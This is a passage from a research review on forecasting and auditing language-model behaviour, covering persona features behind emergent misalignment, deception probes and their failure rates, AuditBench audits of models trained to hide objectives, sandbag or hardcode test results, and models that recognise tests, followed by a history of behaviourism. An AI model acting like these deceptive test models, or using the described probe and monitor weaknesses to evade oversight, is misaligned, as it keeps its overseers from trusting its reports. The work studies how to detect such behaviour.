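Other work supports the idea that persona features cause emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and weakening them brought misaligned models almost back to normal. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early in a model's pretraining still worked on the finished chatbot. This matters because researchers can only use a feature to predict the effects of fine-tuning if it exists beforehand.

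Nadaf tested this directly by finding a small set of persona directions in a Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning, then removing them from the activations throughout training. This cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being taught, so the intervention did not selectively block the broader misalignment.

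Nadaf's forecasts show how a high correlation can mislead. For each test prompt, Nadaf calculated how the first step of training would shift the model's preference between a misaligned answer and an aligned one. These calculations predicted the shift after up to 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, but mostly because they identified prompts on which the model's preferences change easily whatever the training data. They also indicated that insecure code would do more harm than the same code in an educational setting. But when the fine-tuned models wrote their own answers, those trained on insecure code were misaligned 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5 to 8.0 per cent.

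Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, asked why a fine-tuned model misbehaves on some questions and not others. The model's activations on each question, recorded before the harmful fine-tuning, explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in its later scores. The scores of the pre-trained model, before it became a chatbot, had an average correlation of about 0.3 with those of the fine-tuned model, which corresponds to about 9 per cent of the variation. This suggests that activations are a better predictor than past behaviour, but the comparison is rough. Activations on a question reflect what the question is about, so a forecaster who read the question might have done equally well.

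*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method for finding persona vectors fails for some traits, although researchers can sometimes borrow a vector from a related model. The vectors also do not fully describe the character that training produces. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona account does not predict how coherent that character will be, or whether it explains everything the model does.

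### Fair comparisons

The results so far do not separate three advantages one forecaster can have over another: more information, more computing time, and a chance to see the outcome first. A fair comparison would remove all three.

In the contest described earlier, where only one of two forecasters has the model's activations, everything else they know should be the same. Huang and colleagues gave all their methods the same sets of examples, but counterfactual simulation also used information from years of research into how models do these tasks. The forecaster without activations should use the best available method of reading the data rather than a keyword filter, and probes for deception should be compared with an equally strong method.

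Computing time matters because a behavioural forecaster can use it to run more tests. If counterfactual simulation copies activations into 20 familiar prompts, it takes about 20 times as much computing time as producing one answer. A behavioural forecaster could use that time to ask the question in 20 different ways and see whether the answers agree. The method in *From Data to Behavior* took 449 seconds to predict the effect of fine-tuning one model, much less than the 2,519 seconds the fine-tuning itself took. But in 449 seconds someone could also complete about 18 per cent of the training and look at how the model behaves.

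The forecasters must also commit themselves before anyone measures the behaviour, including to which features they will use. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) is a good model for this. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change one behaviour, and it often changes others as well. The forecast for the effect of vector i on behaviour j is

M(i, j) = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

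where vᵢ is the vector, W is a matrix that estimates how a change in an early layer carries through to a later one, and rⱼ is a probe for behaviour j in that later layer. The researchers fit W and the probes on ordinary text, without any steering, so the method never sees the side effects it has to predict.

For training data, the main obstacle used to be a shortage of cases, since researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) has now released 6,575, covering eight behaviours. The two forecasters could compete on datasets from this collection that neither had seen. The most useful would be pairs like those of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, which teach the same false fact and look equally harmless but have different effects.

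## Detecting latent knowledge and deception from behaviour and from internals

Researchers can check a forecast of a model's behaviour by running the model. To check a claim that the model is lying, they also have to establish what it believed when it answered, because a false answer might be an honest mistake. Most research on AI lie detection counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, which is a broader category than deceptive computation.

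### How a deception probe works

A deception probe reads a model's activations and scores how likely it is that the model is lying. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) follows a recipe from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues:

1. Give the model statements about the world, some with an instruction to be honest and some with an instruction to be dishonest.
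2. Record the activations at each layer as the model processes the words of each statement.
3. For each layer, fit a vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high when the activations h come from a dishonest example and low when they come from an honest one.
4. Keep the layer whose probe best separates honest from deceptive answers in a second dataset.
5. Score a new answer by averaging w·h + b over its tokens.

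The labels record which instruction the model received, not what it believed, so a probe could do well in training just by detecting an instruction to be dishonest.

Researchers also need a threshold above which an answer counts as a lie. They often set it so that only 1 per cent of ordinary answers exceed it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies at this threshold. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 per cent.

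Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, of which 1,000 are lies. At the corrected rate, the probe would flag 732 of the lies and about 9,990 honest answers, so only about 7 per cent of the flagged answers would be lies.

### The shortage of clear examples

To measure any detector's error rate, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have enough such examples. The cases that matter most for safety involve strategic deception, where a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Smith and colleagues find three problems with the usual examples.

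Some behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be planning to mislead its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. We could test this by watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be trying to deceive her, or may just have learned to give wrong answers when it sees that name, and one transcript isn't enough to tell which.

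Other examples may be fiction, and an author who writes a lying character isn't trying to fool the reader. In one test from the MASK benchmark, the model plays an agent who guards a secret facility and has a reason to hide a breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and gaze, as if it were writing a scene in a novel.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Gemini may have sincerely accepted the new identity. If a detector finds no deception in this case, researchers can't tell whether the detector failed or the model was honest.

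One remedy is to use a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, researchers can be fairly confident in labelling its answer deceptive. But a test limited to such cases can't show whether a probe would catch a lie that the model had not written about. Cooney and colleagues describe a similar circularity, in which researchers already need some way of detecting the lie to prove that the model holds the contrary belief.

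Researchers tried to reduce this problem by fine-tuning 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. One was trained to believe that the user is female. Asked directly, it said that it had no information about the user's gender. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. The translation revealed latent knowledge that the model had denied when asked directly. Models trained to hold a belief about the user's gender were also tested on questions unlike those in training. Those built on the newer of two base models showed the intended belief in their reasoning or answers in 78 per cent of cases.

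### Error rates on different kinds of lie

Cooney and colleagues compared detectors on lies that a prompt instructed the model to tell and on lies that came from fine-tuning. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|
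| Apollo probe (the recipe above) | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of yes and no on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the chain of thought as well as the answer, scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies. The comparison favours this detector, because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies whose chain of thought showed the hidden belief.

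The Apollo probe's low score is partly due to its threshold, which was set on ordinary text and was wrong for these models. The probe still tended to score lies above honest answers, with an AUC of 0.75 on the trained-in lies.

In other tests, probes have ranked answers the wrong way round. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on general examples of deception and tested them on four specific kinds of lie by a model from the company Mistral. They also trained a separate probe on each kind. These are the results for a simple linear probe about two-thirds of the way through the network:

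| Kind of lie | AUC, general probe | Lies caught by general probe | AUC, probe trained on this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.84 | 99% | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects | 0.31 | 76% | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0% | 0.95 |

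An AUC of 0.13 means that the probe usually gave the honest answer the higher deception score. The last column shows that the activations did differ between lies and honest answers for each kind of lie. But a probe trained and tested on one kind of lie can separate the two groups using any difference between them, such as the wording of a refusal, so its success doesn't show that it detects lying.

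### The same denial from two models

If two models both deny having a certain goal and only one has it, a reader can't tell from the denials which one is lying. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes could detect the lie.

They trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts in which the conversation itself shows whether a statement is false. In many, an assistant answers a question and then says whether its answer was accurate. Their most flexible probe is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. They tried it on eight models with hidden behaviours, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. After removing the chain of thought, they compared each model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have.

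The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at mathematics. Cooney and colleagues had found probes much less useful on this kind of model, so the larger training set and more flexible probe seem to have helped.

However, a behavioural method did just as well. It asks the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compares the probabilities of the two replies:

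score = log p(No) − log p(Yes)

In a hypothetical example, a model gives "No" a probability of 0.02 after an honest answer and 0.2 after a lie. It would usually print "Yes" both times, but the score would rise from about −3.9 to −1.4. Across the eight models, this score had a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. These probabilities are outputs, so the probe has an advantage only over someone who sees just the printed words.

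In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues found which answer a model consistently gave to a multiple-choice question, then used a hint to make it change its answer. The probe detected this change better than the model's own probabilities did in the smallest Qwen model and two of the Nemotron models. In the larger Qwen models, both methods were nearly perfect.

One model built for the study promotes a fictional company called Bird Labs to business customers and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. The probe flagged 94 per cent of its false denials to business customers and only 2 per cent of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users may believe it has no hidden goal. If so, an auditor who tested the model only as a free user could get an honest denial and miss the goal.

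The probes also detected false answers about politically sensitive subjects from models developed in China, with an AUC of at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. This could be useful to someone whose only available judges are models with the same bias. The researchers labelled the answers with a model from Anthropic, which is a behavioural method, so internal evidence is needed only when no independent judge is available.

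### A judge that uses its own knowledge

An open contest in July 2026, in which nineteen teams built lie detectors for language models, also produced close results. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect model and consult a small trusted model. White-box detectors could also use the suspect's activations and output probabilities. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, reached a mean AUC of 0.926 in the black-box track and 0.945 in the white-box track. The team that overtook it on the last day scored roughly 0.95 and 0.97. These were validation scores, and the organisers planned to decide the final ranking on unreleased data.

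EleutherAI's white-box entry relied mainly on its black-box method. It added the probabilities the suspect gave when asked to assess its own answer, and used an activation probe only when the conversation involved tools and contained no factual claim to check. The group had found that each of the five linear probes it examined gave reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

One of its experiments helps explain why the black-box methods did so well. The researchers chose 60 trivia questions that a model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired all 120 with the same reply, in which the model apologises and says it doesn't know. The reply is false for the first 60 and true for the rest. Three judge models distinguished the two groups with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76, although the replies were identical. Whether a judge could answer the question predicted the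 group even better, with an AUC of about 0.82.

The judge can detect latent knowledge without looking inside the other model because language models learn from much of the same text and so tend to know the same things. But this depends on the knowledge being common. When the models denied something about themselves, with no outside fact to check, the judges did no better than chance.

### Audits for hidden objectives

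The detectors described so far judge answers to known questions. Auditors often have a harder job because they don't know what the model might be hiding. Marks and colleagues (2025) set up such a case at Anthropic by training a model to exploit flaws in how its reward was calculated, then training it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. In a later auditing exercise, auditors with only black-box access failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

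People can play such a game only once, since they know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and in each set of runs it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

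| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | Outputs | 30.9% |
| A second model writes openings that the target must continue | Outputs | 51.6% |
| The target writes messages as if it were the user, from varied prompts | Outputs | 53.2% |
| The target continues varied passages of plain text | Outputs | 58.0% |
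| A vector added to the activations to make the target more honest | Activations | 22.3% |

The other tools that use activations did better than this vector, but none matched the three best black-box tools. With the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on targets that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. They made almost no difference on targets trained on examples of the behaviour itself. With the stronger training against confession, the tools made the results slightly worse for both groups.

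One hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the target. A sparse autoencoder showed active features related to regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy and succeed in 8 of 16 runs. Two of the black-box tools raised its success to 15 of 16 runs. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped with that one, but when the target wrote messages as a user, the user claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent inferred the rest of the behaviour.

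The agent didn't always guess correctly when it had useful evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The benchmark measures how well one fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses these tools, and a better investigator might learn much more from them.

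### Models that recognise a test

All the behavioural methods depend on the assumption that a model's answers in a test show how it would behave in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens this assumption. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of situations of a certain kind, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, 200 test cases will show about one instance of misbehaviour instead of ten. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct this underestimate.

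Many published tests seem easy to recognise. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written various prompts, it very often named AI safety researchers or AI engineers for the MASK prompts, but seldom for prompts from real users. The question itself may have led the model to look for signs of a test, so the result doesn't show that the model recognises tests unprompted, only that it can when prompted to think about it.

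Activations can provide evidence without that question. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained a probe to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use, then applied it to datasets used to study deception. The probe classed as tests all the prompts about insider trading, 94.2 per cent of those about deliberate underperformance, 80.6 per cent of those about role-play and 37 per cent of those in a set called AI Liar. These figures measure only how the probe classifies the prompts. To show that recognising a test changes what a model does, researchers have to intervene on the activations.

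### Concepts that a model could put into words

Anthropic researchers did this as part of a broader study. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a pattern of activations makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculate

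J = E[∂h(final) / ∂h]

Here h is the vector of activations at that layer, and h(final) is the vector in the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h would change h(final), and E is an average over token positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a new activation vector by J, then applying the model's usual last step, gives a score for every word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. The averaging picks out concepts that the model is generally ready to put into words, rather than words it is about to output in one context.

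When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model can use such concepts for many purposes. Once "France" is active, for instance, the model can recall France's capital, currency or continent, according to Anthropic's summary. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

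In alignment tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional" even though the model hadn't said it suspected a test. Removing these representations could bring out previously absent harmful behaviour. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of its reward system, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model inclined to write malicious code.

The researchers knew how they had trained these two models, which makes it easier to see which words are important. AuditBench suggests that an auditor without this knowledge might miss them. The logit lens, a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens, gave the auditing agent little help there. The basic version of the Jacobian lens covers only single-token concepts. Its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network, and it doesn't describe most of what the model represents. A word such as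 "trick" in the results also doesn't show whether the model intends a trick, suspects one or is just reading about one.

The theory behind the lens did make a successful prediction about behaviour. If a model reasons with concepts it is ready to express, training it to express different ones should change how it behaves, even when its output doesn't mention them. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations largely undid the improvement.

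### Which questions needed internal evidence

Behavioural tools matched or outperformed internal ones when a good question could draw out the difference. A judge could use its own knowledge to tell whether another model knew a trivia answer, and asking for a French translation revealed what a model believed about the user. In AuditBench, varied prompts uncovered more hidden behaviours than any tool that read activations. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, likewise got their best results on a range of lying models from prompts that encourage honesty and from fine-tuning against deception.

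Internal evidence helped when the printed answers were the same and the auditor had no independent judge or couldn't see the model's probabilities. In detecting sabotage by AI agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe was also far cheaper to run than the best monitor that read only the agents' actions, and its AUC on one benchmark was slightly higher (0.987 versus 0.977).

Evaluation awareness is the clearest case for internal evidence, because if a model can recognise tests, all of its recorded behaviour may be misleading. Even there, the most convincing result came from changing the model's representations and observing its behaviour.

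## The change from behaviourism to cognitive psychology as a precedent

Psychologists spent much of the twentieth century arguing about whether a science of behaviour has to mention anything inside the animal. Behaviourists, who tried to do without internal states, made two separate claims, and the experiments used against them bear mainly on one. In the usual account, which does not separate these claims, experiments showed that behaviourists needed internal states after all, and cognitive psychologists took over. If that account is right, alignment researchers have a precedent for expecting behaviour-level theory to fail.

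Behaviourism's rule about evidence is that only behaviour counts as data. The rule was a reaction against introspection, in which people reported on their own minds, because laboratories struggled to reproduce one another's introspective results. Behaviourism's claim about explanation is that psychologists do not need inner states to explain behaviour. Several leading behaviourists accepted the rule but rejected the claim. Clark Hull, for example, used inner variables such as drive and habit strength. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, he tied each variable to observable events and aimed to calculate the probability of every response on every trial.

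### Skinner's pigeons

The best-known defence of the claim about explanation is Skinner's *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (1950). Skinner uses "theory" narrowly, to mean any explanation of behaviour that appeals to events at another level, described in different terms. Such explanations may appeal to events in the nervous system, mental events such as expectations, or quantities not directly observed, such as the strength of a bond between stimulus and response. He complains that inner events distract psychologists, though he does not deny that they happen or that other sciences can study them. Someone who says that a rat runs because it expects food still has to explain the expectation, and will be tempted to stop before doing so.

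Skinner preferred to find a good measure of behaviour, which for him was the rate of responding, and relate it to conditions an experimenter can change. When a pigeon has learned to peck a key for food and the food stops, it gradually pecks less. A common theory was that responding builds up an inner inhibition, and that tiring responses build up more of it. Skinner put a pigeon in a jacket and varied how far it had to stretch to reach the key. If the theory were right, the bird should have kept pecking slowly for a while after he moved it from a difficult position to an easy one, but its rate changed immediately.

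Skinner suggested instead that a bird slows down because the situation without food is unlike the one in which it learned. Nine pigeons that had learned to peck a yellow triangle pecked far less when he replaced it with a red one, and sped up again when he brought the yellow one back. He then fed birds at irregular intervals, some longer than 21 minutes, to make long stretches without food familiar. After enough training, one bird pecked more than 6,000 times without food, with little change in its rate. In neural network terms, Skinner attributed the slowdown to a difference between training and test conditions, then reduced it by changing the training.

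Another of Skinner's pigeons closely resembles the CoinRun agent. A sample key lit up red or green. When the bird pecked it, two side keys lit up, one in each colour, and the bird could earn food by pecking the one that matched the sample. It learned to match when every match earned food. When food later came at most about once a minute, it began to ignore the green samples and pecked red whenever red appeared. Skinner noticed that always choosing one colour earned practically as much food as matching.

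To correct this, he rewarded the bird for choosing the opposite colour, a task it could not solve by preferring one colour. When he went back to rewarding matches, the bird matched both colours. Skinner had found and removed an unwanted rule without claiming anything about what the pigeon represented. As with the randomly placed coin, he first had to notice which other rules the reward allowed.

Skinner objected to some kinds of theory, but once psychologists knew the relevant variables, he wanted a theory that formally summarised the data in as few terms as possible. A scaling law fitted to the losses of language models would be a theory of this kind.

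### Rats in an unrewarded maze

The classic experiment against behaviourism came twenty years before Skinner's paper. In 1930 Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, and his colleague Charles Honzik put hungry rats in a maze with 14 T-shaped junctions and counted their wrong turns. One group found food at the end from the first day and made steadily fewer wrong turns. Another group never found food and improved much less. A third group found no food until the eleventh day. By the next day, these rats made about as few wrong turns as those that had found food all along.

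If rats learned the route only through reward, the third group should have improved gradually from the eleventh day. Tolman concluded that they had already learned the layout and now had a reason to use it. This is an animal version of latent knowledge, since the rats' earlier behaviour hardly showed what they had learned. But the experimenters revealed it by putting food in the maze and watching what the rats did, without examining their brains.

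In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found that they often exaggerate this result. He disputed their claims that it proved reward unnecessary for learning, that behavioural theories could not explain it, and that Skinner thought learning required reinforcement. A behaviourist might argue that being let out of the maze was itself a small reward, which would also explain why the unfed rats improved a little.

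Even if the rats did learn something about the layout, it need not have been a map. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models the effect with a different internal variable, an estimate of where the animal will go next. In its usual form, the value of being at place s is

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to place s′, with later visits counting for less, R(s′) is the reward there, and the sum covers every place s′. A rat can learn M by wandering through an empty maze. When food appears, only R changes, so the rat can quickly work out which places lead to it. M also depends on the rat's habits of movement. This could help explain an older finding that latent learning varies with the kind of exploration the animals were allowed beforehand.

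A rat that had learned only M would be poor at finding a new shortcut, whereas a rat with a map should find it. In the 1940s, Tolman and two colleagues tested this by training 56 rats to follow a winding path to food, then blocking the path and offering them many new ones that spread out like the rays of the sun. Some rats chose the path that led towards the food. But Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, points out that a lamp marked the goal during both training and testing, so the rats could have headed for the light. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis published in 2026, reports that the result replicates poorly and finds little evidence that the animals take shortcuts.

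According to Delmore, Tolman never gave up behaviourism either. In 1959 he still described his inner variables as "merely an aid to thinking" and used them to predict what an animal would do. His dispute with other behaviourists was partly about physiology. He accused behaviourism's founder, John Watson, of "premature neurologizing". So in arguing for inner variables, Tolman was also arguing against relying on the nervous system to explain them.

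### Chomsky's review of *Verbal Behavior*

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner tried to explain human speech in the terms he had used for pigeons. The linguist Noam Chomsky criticised the book in a 1959 review. He argued that words such as "stimulus" and "reinforcement" have fairly definite meanings in the laboratory because an experimenter controls the lights and the food, but that they do not apply to most conversation if they keep those meanings. He also argued that when the words are used more loosely, they just rename ordinary mental terms and are no more scientific than the terms they replace.

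One of Chomsky's examples is a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner could say that some subtle property of the painting controlled this response. But the person might have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, and Skinner would then have to name a different property. If we can identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, we cannot use it to predict the response. Chomsky also pointed out that children soon produce and understand sentences they have never heard, without much careful training. He concluded that a theory of language has to consider what the child's internal structure contributes.

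The psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale replied in 1970. He read Skinner's book as a hypothesis that the principles found in animal laboratories also apply to speech, and argued that a lack of direct experiments did not refute it. He also complained that Chomsky had attacked doctrines Skinner did not hold, such as the idea that rewards work by reducing a drive. That complaint seems fair, but it does not answer Chomsky's objection about the painting. A behaviourist should take that objection seriously because it is about whether the theory predicts behaviour.

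### Timing a mental rotation

Cognitive psychologists soon found ways to make specific predictions from internal processes. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults pairs of drawings. Each drawing showed an object made of ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. Each person saw 1,600 pairs and pulled one lever if the two objects had the same shape and another if they did not. In the matching pairs, the objects differed in orientation by 0 to 180 degrees. In the other pairs, one object was a rotated mirror image of the other, so nobody could tell them apart by a single distinctive feature.

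People gave the wrong answer only 3.2 per cent of the time. For matching pairs, they took about one second when the two objects had the same orientation, and between four and six seconds, depending on the person, when the objects were 180 degrees apart. The time rose linearly with the angle, by roughly one second for every 60 degrees on average. It rose no faster when the object was rotated in depth than when it was rotated on the page, although rotation in depth changes the drawing much more.

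The participants said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other. Shepard and Metzler treated these reports cautiously, but the response times fit them well. If people had compared the drawings as flat patterns, it would be hard to explain why turning an object in depth took no longer than turning it in the plane of the picture. The experiment thus supported a particular internal process while keeping to the behaviourists' rule about evidence, since the data were lever pulls and their timing.

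### Images or sentences

Psychologists still disagreed about what people were rotating. Some thought a mental image is stored in a spatial form, rather like a picture, while others thought it consists of abstract statements, in the same format as the meaning of a sentence. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behavioural data could not show which view was right. Nobody can test a representation without also assuming a process that uses it, and a change in the assumed process can offset a change in the assumed representation.

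Suppose that, according to the picture theory, people turn what they see into an image (E), transform the image (T) and then choose a response (D). Let f be a rule that translates every possible image into its own list of statements, and f⁻¹ the rule that translates it back. A rival theory can then use

E′ = fE, T′ = fTf⁻¹, D′ = Df⁻¹

When we compose these steps, each f cancels with an f⁻¹, so D′T′E′ = DTE and the two theories predict the same responses. The matrix Q played the role of f for the hidden vectors in the example with the cat and the truck.

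Reaction times require more care, because translating back and forth could slow the rival process down. But we can give it steps that work directly on the statements. The table compares four simple theories of mental rotation:

| Representation | Process | Extra time for a difference of 120 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| A picture | Turns by one degree every sixtieth of a second | 2 seconds |
| A picture | Jumps to the new orientation in one step | None |
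| Statements such as "the long arm points to 40 degrees" | Changes every angle by one degree every sixtieth of a second | 2 seconds |
| The same statements | Replaces every angle in one step | None |

Shepard and Metzler's results count against both theories in which the change happens in one step, but they do not distinguish between the two gradual ones. A supporter of the picture theory may feel that turning gradually is natural for a picture and arbitrary for a list of statements. That is a reason to prefer the picture theory, but not a strong one, because a computer doesn't have to turn a grid of dots gradually either.

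Anderson applied the same reasoning to arguments against pictures. Critics said that mental images seem to come already interpreted, while a picture is only a pattern of light and dark. He described a theory in which someone remembers a chess position as several overlapping pictures, each covering a meaningful part of the board and carrying labels such as "knight attacks king". He did not think this theory was especially plausible, but it showed how a theory that still relies on pictures could escape the objection.

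He acknowledged limits to his conclusion. Considerations such as simplicity and efficiency might show whether people use one format for everything or separate formats for words and pictures. He also made an exception for decisive physiological evidence.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusion. Among other assumptions, he rejected the claim that an invertible function always connects the states of the two theories. For example, if the statements record how many bends an object has but not the length of each arm, two pictures that differ only in arm length will translate into the same list, and nobody can translate the list back. The statement theory then predicts that people will confuse objects that they could tell apart under the picture theory. Anderson's supporters could add statements about length,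 but they would be changing their theory in response to behaviour. So Anderson's argument works for two formats that carry the same information, but fails when one omits information that affects behaviour.

### What the episode supports

The history gives some support to the view that theories need internal variables. The idea that rats store information about a maze explains why food changed their behaviour so quickly, and the idea of mental rotation connects hundreds of reaction times with a single rate. However, internal variables did not always lead to good predictions. The theory of inhibition failed with Skinner's pigeon, and the prediction about shortcuts has not held up well. Skinner's hypothesis about novelty, by contrast, led him to a training schedule that worked.

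The precedent supports positing internal states much more strongly than it supports white-box access, because these psychologists inferred inner variables from behaviour such as wrong turns and lever pulls. Someone who thinks behaviour is enough for alignment can therefore accept the precedent in full. The behavioral selection model already posits internal states without looking inside the system.

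Anderson's argument is a better precedent for studying a model's internal representations. Psychologists had a reasonably clear question about representation, and behavioural evidence seemed unable to answer it. Even so, a safety engineer would need a further reason to care which theory is true, such as the two mechanisms responding differently to retraining.

There may not have been a single revolution to use as a precedent. The historian of psychology Thomas Leahey argued in 1992 that the revolutions in American psychology were largely mythical and that the field changed more gradually. Delmore reads Tolman's cognitive maps as part of a debate among behaviourists. Abramson (2013), in *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution*, complains that textbooks present only the most extreme behaviourists and leave out neobehaviourists such as Hull and Tolman, who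 used inner variables. He adds that psychologists have no accepted test for whether a behaviour is cognitive. If he is right, it is hard to say exactly what behaviourism failed to explain.

### Machine behaviour and machine psychology

In *Machine Behaviour* (2019), Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed studying AI systems the way biologists study animals, by observing what they do in their environments. The proposal borrows four questions from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, about the mechanism that produces a behaviour, how the behaviour develops, what function it serves and how it evolved. Because it asks about mechanism, the proposal is not behaviourist in Skinner's sense, despite its name. For a video recommender, the questions would include its algorithm and training as well as its effects on viewers. Rahwan and colleagues also wanted to study groups of machines, and machines and people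 together, where knowing how one system works may not be enough to predict what happens.

Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues' *Machine Psychology*, which first appeared in 2023, is closer to the cognitive psychologists' approach. It proposes treating language models as participants in psychological experiments, for example on reasoning errors or on understanding what other people believe. Researchers can do this without seeing a model's weights. They have to write new test questions, because a model may have been trained on the published ones. They also have to vary the wording to check that the result does not depend on it.

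Tomer Ullman (2023) showed why such checks matter. In one standard test, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and someone who cannot see inside reads the label. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that the person would believe the bag contained chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model gave the same answer, even though the person could now see the popcorn. Its earlier success was therefore poor evidence that it kept track of what the person could see. Ullman found this with another behavioural test, much as Skinner had found his pigeon's preference for red.

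After reviewing 25 studies in machine psychology, Lea Löhn and colleagues (2024) raised the broader objection that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a language model. They found that researchers lacked good ways to check whether it does, and that many of the studies were hard to reproduce.

Machine psychologists cannot simply copy Shepard and Metzler's method, because a standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether the question is easy or hard. Researchers can therefore learn little from its response time about the steps it takes. A model's chain of thought may be longer when a problem is harder, but it need not match the model's internal processing. However, researchers can restart the same model from the same weights as often as they like, whereas Tolman could not return a rat to its original state after it had explored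 his maze and try a different reward schedule.

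## What neuroscience shows about recovering mechanisms

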